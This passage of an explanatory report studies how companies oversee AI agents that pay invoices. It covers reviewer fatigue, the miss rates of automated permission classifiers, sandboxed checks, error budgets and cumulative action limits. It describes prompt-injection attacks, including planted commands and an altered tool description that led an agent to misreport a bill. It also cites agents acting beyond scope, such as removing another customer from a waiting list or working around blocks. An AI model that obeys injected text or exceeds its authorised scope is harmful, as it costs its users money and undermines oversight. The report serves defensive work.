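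Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

### When more review catches less

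If attention declines with use, sending more actions to people can make a pipeline less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse. For request number ℓ beyond C, the chance of catching a harmful action is

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), but never below 0.2

With C set at 25, the reviewer catches half of harmful actions by the fiftieth request and a fifth from the sixty-fifth onwards. In a simulation with 125 coding actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. That fell to 42% when the guard sent only 64% of actions to the reviewer and allowed the rest.

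By this curve, a reviewer in the invoice company who reads 240 requests in one go would catch only about 35% of the harmful ones. If the company sent its 42 reviewers only the 1,000 requests it judged riskiest, about 24 each, alongside other work, they would catch every harmful action among those requests. The company would therefore catch more harmful actions this way if the 1,000 requests included more than 35% of all the harmful ones.

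Turan assumed the curve rather than measuring it, so the result shows only what would happen if people behaved this way. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at 17%, far below 100%. Choosing the riskiest requests is also hard. When Turan had a model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately on what was risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement).

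### When output outruns review

Software companies have already experienced this shortage of reviewers. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

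Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives approximate amounts:

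| For every 100 pull requests at the start | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an automated review | 19 | 260 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but about nine times as many changes had no human review. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

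This did not visibly harm the code. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and outages, and that this company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was unusually keen on them. Payments are also harder to reverse than code, so the invoice company can't rely on a similar result.

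Review hasn't declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before AI agents came into use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Review may therefore decline most where a few people submit a lot of automated work.

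Adding automated review doesn't necessarily help people keep up. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### A check in two stages

An automated check is a program or second model that allows or blocks an action without involving a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail. Many actions never reach the check. Read-only tools are exempt, and so are edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can review and reverse them. Users can exempt other specific actions, but auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow any code to run.

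All remaining actions go to a second model, the classifier. Its input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because they might contain injected commands.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. An allowed action runs immediately. If the action is blocked, the classifier considers the same input again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for any final block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

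In March 2026, Anthropic reported the check's miss rates and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only actions that the first has blocked. It can release them but can't block anything new, so it can only lower false alarms and raise misses. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had blocked, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the data leaks it had caught.

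In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Similarly, a clerk's note to "sort out" a supplier's account doesn't authorise an agent to lift a payment hold.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that auto mode let Claude work nine times as long between interruptions as the previous default did. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Scripted runs still started with manual approval, so a company that builds an unattended pipeline on Claude Code has to choose its own form of checking.

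### What these error rates mean at scale

With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly block 800 of 200,000 steps a day. The first stage alone would wrongly block 17,000. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 800, the company would need more than three full-time reviewers. The company can reduce the number of wrong blocks by exempting steps that only read. If three steps in ten write something, as in the original ten-step run, the check would examine 60,000 actions and wrongly block about 240, assuming the same error rate. An agent can also get past many wrong blocks by finding another way to do the task.

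People who review blocked actions face the same monotony as before. With two harmful actions a day and a 17% miss rate, the check would catch about 1.7 of them a day. If it also blocked 800 harmless actions a day, only about one in 480 blocked actions would be harmful.

The misses matter more for the company's losses. At $1,250 per uncaught action, a 17% miss rate would leave an expected loss of $425 a day, just under the $500 limit. But Anthropic measured the 17% on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would put the expected loss between about $225 and $750 a day. That range also assumes that a check built for programming works equally well on payments.

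The miss rate also depends on how clearly people word their requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate far above 17%. Determined attackers have got past automated checks of this kind. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's August results on injected commands but wanted more independent confirmation.

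### Do two checks multiply?

A company might hope to fix an imperfect check by adding another. Suppose an action goes ahead only if both checks allow it. If they fail independently, the share of harmful actions that gets past both is

combined miss rate = first miss rate × second miss rate

Two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1%, but checks that share errors, like the voting copies described earlier, would miss more. The benefit of a second check depends on how often it misses the harmful actions that the first let through.

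In its test with paid testers, Anthropic reported how often the person and the automated check disagreed, which allows a direct comparison. The other two numbers in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| Dangerous commands | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. People caught only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked, presumably because some commands look harmless to people and models alike. With both in place, 10.4% of all commands would have got through. If people had failed independently of the check, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 (13.6%), and 9.5% of all commands would have got through.

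Most of the shortfall here comes from the testers' low detection rate, since even independent testers would have helped little. Shared blind spots would matter more if the reviewers were better. Two model-based checks may have even more blind spots in common, so a second check is more useful if it examines different evidence from the first.

### Judging the effect of an action

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a check that does this. They point out that the same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. For example, a command to clear out old files before rebuilding a program runs a script stored with the project. That script deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A check that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

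A system called Caper first runs the agent's command in a closed-off copy of the project with no network access. It records which files changed, what protected data the command read and where the command tried to connect. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

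Without any check, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of 682 programming tasks that invited harm. Each of five checks that judged only text, including auto mode, lowered the rate to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and Caper lowered it to 6.7%. In a second test, Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of those tasks with auto mode and in 7.8% with Caper. Auto mode's classifier was a substitute model, so Anthropic's own version might do better.

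Judging the same text more strictly was a poor substitute for the report. Without the report, harm in the second test was 17.6%, but Caper's model also blocked 61.8% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of those tasks. The median delay was 3.2 seconds per approval, and the cost was 1.9 cents per task, hardly more than without the report.

Caper has only been tested on shell commands, and not against attackers who adapt to it. Payments also can't be tried out before they are made. But if the harness holds the payment and the ledger entry until the end of the run, as described earlier, it can first give the check the account that would receive the money, the amount that would remain on the purchase order and the total the supplier has received that month. At 1.9 cents per invoice, this would cost $190 a day.

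### What should still go to a person?

Human review is worth its cost, on average, when

chance of harm × chance the reviewer catches it × loss prevented > cost of the review

A two-minute review costs $1.33 at $40 an hour. Suppose two in every 10,000 payments are harmful and a reviewer would catch half of them. Reviewing a payment is worth the cost only if a mistake would lose more than about $13,300. If an automated check has already stopped 83% of harmful payments, the threshold rises to about $78,000. But if 1% of payments to recently changed bank accounts are harmful even after that check, reviewing one is worth the cost if a mistake would lose more than about $270.

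This approach is called risk-tiered review, and it has support from industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to go to people. It also lists alternatives to approving every action, such as reviewing plans in advance and flagging actions that nobody can undo. The invoice company could divide 1,000 reviews a day, or 0.5% of its steps, among its four reviewers like this:

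| What people review (illustration) | Reviews per day |
|---|---|
| Plans for invoices that need an unusual combination of actions | 500 |
| The largest payments | 200 |
| Blocked actions the agent can't work around, and payments to recently changed accounts | 100 |
| A random sample of other payments | 200 |

**Plans.** People seem to engage with plans more than with single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about the approach rather than safety, so the 39% isn't a detection rate. Still, a plan lets a reviewer notice harm that no single step reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Updating a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier are both ordinary steps,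 but if a plan does both because of one email, someone should check by phone first. The company should approve recurring plans once, as a fixed workflow, and save its reviewers for new ones, so that reviewing 125 plans a day each doesn't become routine.

**Irreversible actions.** Since the company treats every payment as irreversible, it has to choose which ones to review by size. Reviewing the largest payments may cost more than it saves on average, but the company also limits how much it can lose in any single event. The customers in Vorwerck also keep some actions for human review. One engineer checks every tool call himself when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at another company doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, but it too still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

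**Unusual cases.** The company can't test every rare path in advance, but the harness can use simple rules to pick out many unusual invoices, such as those that involve a first payment to a supplier or an amount far from the usual one. It should also send for review any invoice the agent flags as uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this doesn't show that it asks at the right moments.

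**Random samples.** The first three groups contain only cases that someone expected to be risky. A random sample can reveal a fault that nobody thought of, provided it includes payments the automated check allowed. If a fault affects 1% of payments, a daily sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected payment. Sampling is a poor way to find isolated mistakes. If two of each day's 10,000 payments are harmful, the sample will include one only about every 25 days.

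The company also needs to know what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewers notice. The invoice company could add five false payment requests a day that the harness would never send to the bank. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the company can put 70% into the formula above. If they catch 14, as Anthropic's testers did, sending them more requests won't help, and the company should first send fewer requests with better information. The 2026 paper also recommends moving people between tasks to limit fatigue and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from the result, such as a manager with a bonus for paying invoices on time.

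## How is a limit on total risk set, enforced and tested?

Access limits, checks and recovery all reduce the invoice company's expected loss. The company also needs a way to notice when losses reach its limit anyway, and a rule for what to do then. Engineers who run large online services already have such a rule for outages.

### Error budgets

Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping its services running. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues against aiming for perfect reliability, because each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the last, and users often can't notice it. Instead, the people responsible for a service agree on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the error budget is the remaining 0.1% that are allowed to fail.

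*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 of them may fail. Developers can keep releasing new versions until failures exceed that number. They must then stop all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back on target. If a single incident causes more than a fifth of the allowed failures, the team must investigate it and address the root cause. Stopping changes helps because changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

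For the invoice company, a limit of $500 a day comes to $14,000 over four weeks. At an average loss of $1,250 each, that covers 11 uncaught harmful actions. If the company exceeds the limit, it stops adding invoices and tools and stops giving its agents more freedom.

With so few events, chance matters a good deal. The table assumes that each uncaught action costs exactly $1,250 and that they occur independently.

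| True expected loss per day (illustration) | Chance of going over budget in four weeks |
|---|---|
| $250 | 1% |
| $500 | 44% |
| $1,000 | 99% |

A pipeline running exactly at its limit would therefore go over budget almost half the time. Google aims to beat its targets only slightly, to avoid wasting effort. The invoice company has to stay well below its limit to avoid frequent stops.

### What carries over to agents

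The main idea carries over well. The company decides in advance how much failure it will accept and what it will do when failures reach that amount. Deciding in advance prevents an argument after each bad week between the manager who wants more invoices paid and the accountant who has to recover the money. Google Cloud (2018) recommends counting failures over a rolling period, so that the response depends less on the date of a failure.

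However, an error budget treats failures as interchangeable, and an agent's failures differ enormously in size. The million-dollar diversion of payments in the earlier illustration would use up 71 four-week budgets, or about five and a half years of allowed losses. Google says engineers should promptly fix a contacts service that sometimes fails to show profile pictures, but considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if it shows one user's private contacts to another. The invoice company likewise needs a separate rule for severe harm. For example, it could halt all payments after a single attempt by an agent to edit bank details, and resume them only once someone has investigated.

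Stopping changes is also less effective for agents, because a pipeline can pay a forged invoice even if its code stays the same. When the budget runs out, the company has to restrict the agents, for example by returning them to read-only work. Google Cloud warns that changes pile up during a freeze and then cause a series of failures when releases resume. Unpaid invoices would also pile up if the agents stopped paying them all at once, so it is better to restrict the agents gradually. The company might have clerks handle payments to new suppliers once it has used half the budget, and larger payments once it has used three-quarters.

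Finally, a website's owners can count a failed request immediately, but a company may not hear about a wrong payment for a month. One solution is to charge each action's estimated expected loss to the budget before the action happens. If an ordinary payment has an expected loss of 3 cents, 10,000 payments a day use about $300 of the budget and leave $200. Suppose 1% of payments to recently changed accounts are harmful even after checks, and each harmful payment would lose $1,250. Every payment to such an account then uses $12.50 of the budget, so the agents can make 16 a day, and clerks handle the rest by phoning the supplier first. This method depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If 2% of these payments were actually harmful, the 16 payments would have an expected loss of $400 instead of $200.

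### RATION: counting what a task accumulates

In computer security, counting actions against a limit is called quantitative risk-based access control. The idea dates from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, but few organisations adopted it. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for AI agents that counts activity, such as tool calls, rather than estimating losses in dollars. All 11 authors list the AI company Perplexity as an affiliation, and four also list a university.

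For an invoice, the system would work as follows:

1. A model reads the company's request and extracts its explicit limits. These can be allowed values (pay only supplier 4417), a maximum for one action ($180) or a total for the run (one payment).
2. The model matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of the tools that past runs used. It also has thresholds for three quantities: all tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outsider, and tokens.
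3. During the run, an ordinary program checks every proposed call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool.
4. If a call would take the run over a threshold, the program holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. The agent can drop the call or propose it again.

Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs, so about 5% of normal runs will exceed any one threshold. At 10,000 invoices a day, that means pausing about 500 normal runs. These pauses do little harm if the agent only has to reconsider. But Du and colleagues suggest that systems with a user present should ask that person, and 500 questions a day would take up half the time of the invoice company's four reviewers. Using the 99th percentile would reduce the number of questions to about 100 a day.

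The thresholds also depend on which runs the company uses to set them. If it used ordinary ten-step invoices, many of the awkward 20-step invoices it added later would trigger a pause. It would have to set new thresholds for those, using runs it has checked for undetected harm.

### What the tests found

Du and colleagues tested RATION against planted commands in four sets of tasks. DTap, the hardest, covers 14 kinds of work.

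| Test | Model | Attack success without RATION | Attack success with RATION | Tasks completed under attack, without | Tasks completed under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

RATION reduced successful attacks without making the agents less useful, which few of the 13 competing defences managed. One defence, which removes tools, cut attack success on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks. On DTap's finance tasks, which include invoices and refunds, RATION cut attack success from 32.8% to 10.3%.

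The near-zero results are limited evidence because three of the four tests used an older model. Attacks almost never succeeded against the newer GPT-5.4 even without a defence (0.0% on AgentDyn and 0.2% on AgentDojo), so the researchers chose GPT-4.1, where a defence could make a measurable difference. The DTap result is better evidence for newer models, and about one in six attacks still succeeded in that test.

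The researchers also added the controls one at a time, which shows how much each kind contributes.

| Controls in place | Attack success, DTap telecom tasks | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also totals, from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of tools, from past runs | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also the thresholds, from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

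Most of the improvement comes from ordinary access limits on single actions. Cumulative limits based on totals stated in the request also helped considerably on AgentDyn. Thresholds based on past runs made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn, these thresholds stopped a few more attacks, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The results therefore support cumulative limits mainly when the number comes from the request.

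### A limit that moves

After each pause, RATION raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value, so that it doesn't keep interrupting an agent with a good reason to continue. As a result, an agent that insists on continuing every time never reaches a final limit. If the invoice company's threshold for reconciling an account starts at 20 changes, it rises to 30 after one pause and to about 101, five times the original, after four.

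An attacker may also have already misled the agent that answers the program's question. Du and colleagues planted text that told the agent to confirm its action at any checkpoint. This attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but it was weak even with no defence, succeeding only 9.0% of the time.

Two stronger attackers, which could revise their text over up to 200 runs per task, succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of telecom tasks. Every success came from altering a tool's description, which RATION trusts. In one case, the agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 but reported $80.00 because the altered description included an instruction to round up. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, both attackers' success rates fell to 1.2%. A company that uses outside connectors should do the same.

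The invoice company could fix the moving threshold by allowing one increase, then ending the run and passing it to a clerk. This would leave two other gaps. The thresholds count activity, so a $1 million payment counts the same as a $10 payment. They also apply to each run separately, so the company still needs the shared count of losses described earlier.

RATION is fairly cheap. On the telecom tasks, it used about a third more tokens than an unprotected agent, which would raise the invoice company's daily bill from $1,000 to about $1,330.

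### How much evidence justifies expansion?

An error budget limits expansion after losses have occurred. Before expanding, the company also wants evidence that harm is rare. Let r be the rate of harmful actions per step. If steps are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful action in n steps is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r or higher with 95% confidence, the company needs enough steps to bring that chance down to 5%:

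(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / r

| Rate to rule out | Steps needed with no harmful action | Days at the old volume (10,000 steps) | Days at the new volume (200,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 600 | 30 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,000 | 150 |

A month without a harmful action at the old volume would show that fewer than one step in 100,000 is harmful. But at the new volume, that rate would allow up to two harmful actions a day. To keep them to one every ten days, as before, the company would have to show that fewer than one step in 2 million is harmful. That would take 600 days at the old volume.

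Growing in stages shortens the wait. If the company at most doubled its volume each time it had enough clean steps to justify the increase, it would reach 200,000 steps a day after about 158 days.

If one harmful action occurs during the trial, the company needs about 474,000 steps to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. If two occur, it needs about 630,000. A safe pipeline can easily fail the shorter test, which is 300,000 steps without a harmful action. If its true rate were half the limit, it would pass only 22% of the time.

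The company in the illustration would almost certainly fail the 6-million-step test because, even with controls, it has an uncaught harmful action about once in 500,000 steps. It stays within $500 a day partly by capping payments, which keeps each loss small, and it can test the cap directly in an afternoon. Similarly, it would need about 20 years to show statistically that the million-dollar diversion happens less than once in seven years, but it can test the database permission and see immediately whether the agent can edit bank details.

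The formula also helps judge published results. Du and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks in which a requested web page was missing. Without protection, the agent did something unsafe in ten of them, usually searching parts of the website that the user had not asked about. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any of the 12. That is a large improvement, but 12 safe runs only rule out a rate of unsafe behavior above about 22%.

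### When a clean record means less

The calculation holds only if the company can detect harm. If it detects only half of all harmful actions, it needs twice as many steps in the trial. If wrong payments take a month to discover, it also has to wait a month after the trial ends before it can count the trial as free of harm.

The test cases also have to resemble future work. Like a staged release, a trial can miss month-end invoices, and if attackers don't know about it, it may include no hostile invoices. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies on the Australian Signals Directorate's website, warns that the results of existing security tests may depend on small changes in wording, that the tests only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during a test. Live work with low payment caps is therefore better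 evidence than a simulation, though the company still has to add hostile invoices.

Harmful actions may also come in clusters, as in the earlier example of a bad instruction change that happens once in 1,000 days. A 30-day trial would miss such a change 97% of the time, however many invoices the company processed, because the change would have only 30 chances to occur.

Any change to the model, instructions, tools or harness also restarts the count. A company that adopts every new model as it comes out may never complete a 158-day plan. The company can keep using the old model for most invoices while the new one builds up a record through staged release.

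### Learning from near-misses

A near-miss is a harmful action that a check, an access limit or a person stops before it causes a loss. Near-misses are more common than losses, so counting them reveals a change in the rate of harmful attempts sooner. In the illustration, agents attempt two harmful actions a day and checks stop 80% of them, which produces about 45 near-misses and 11 losses over four weeks. If attempts doubled, the company would expect about 22 near-misses in a week instead of 11, well before it learned of most of the extra losses.

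The near-miss count can be misleading when the checks change. A drop could mean that agents have improved or that a check has stopped working. The planted errors described earlier can be used to tell which, by measuring the share of harmful actions the checks still catch.

The company's own records may also leave out harm to other people. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A log that recorded only whether the agent finished its task would have shown this as a success.

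### What the surveys can show

Surveys suggest that incidents are common, but they don't measure how often agents cause harm. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. It reports that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates produced the study for Cequence Security, which sells security products and benefits from concern about agents.

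Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* covers a briefing that the AIUC-1 Consortium produced with a Stanford laboratory and more than 40 security executives. It reports a higher share of organisations, 80%, with "risky agent behaviors", including unauthorised system access and improper exposure of data. The briefing also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures, though that figure isn't specific to agents.

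The 65% and the 80% come from different questions, so they don't show whether incidents are rising or falling. Both are shares of organisations and don't account for how many steps their agents ran. The invoice company would answer yes whether it had one harmful action every ten days or two a day. The figures are also uncertain because organisations have poor visibility of their agents. In the Cequence survey, 47% lacked a reliable list of their agents, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days.

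The surveys are more informative about safeguards. About 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to the access their tasks required. Only 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An invoice pipeline at full volume makes more than 400 payments an hour, so a response that took hours would let many bad payments through.

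None of this shows which safeguards reduce incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told Help Net Security that there are not yet any large studies comparing incident rates over time between organisations that use specific technical controls and those that rely on broader governance rules. He considers the field too young for them. He expects technical controls to work better, by analogy with the success of two-step logins, but he co-founded a company that sells AI security. A useful study would need a shared definition of an incident, the number of steps each organisation ran and a record of its safeguards.

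### What official guidance asks

Without such studies, government agencies have based their advice on general security principles. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

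The agencies recommend increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases, with ongoing evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to reduce it after failures. They also recommend rate limits and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. These recommendations fit an error budget well, but the agencies don't say how much harm is acceptable or how many clean runs justify the next phase, so each organisation has to choose those numbers itself.

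People should approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. For moderate-stakes actions, the guidance suggests approval by several agents, but this adds little if the agents share the same errors, as the earlier calculation on voting copies showed.

One of the guidance's examples closely resembles the invoice pipeline. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

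Read strictly, the advice to keep agents to low-risk work means the invoice company shouldn't let an agent order payments at all, because moving money is not low-risk. It could still use the read-only design described earlier, in which a fixed workflow makes the payments. Having people approve only large or unusual payments would take much less work than reviewing them all, but it would depart from that advice. The agencies say that until security practices and tests mature, organisations should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.
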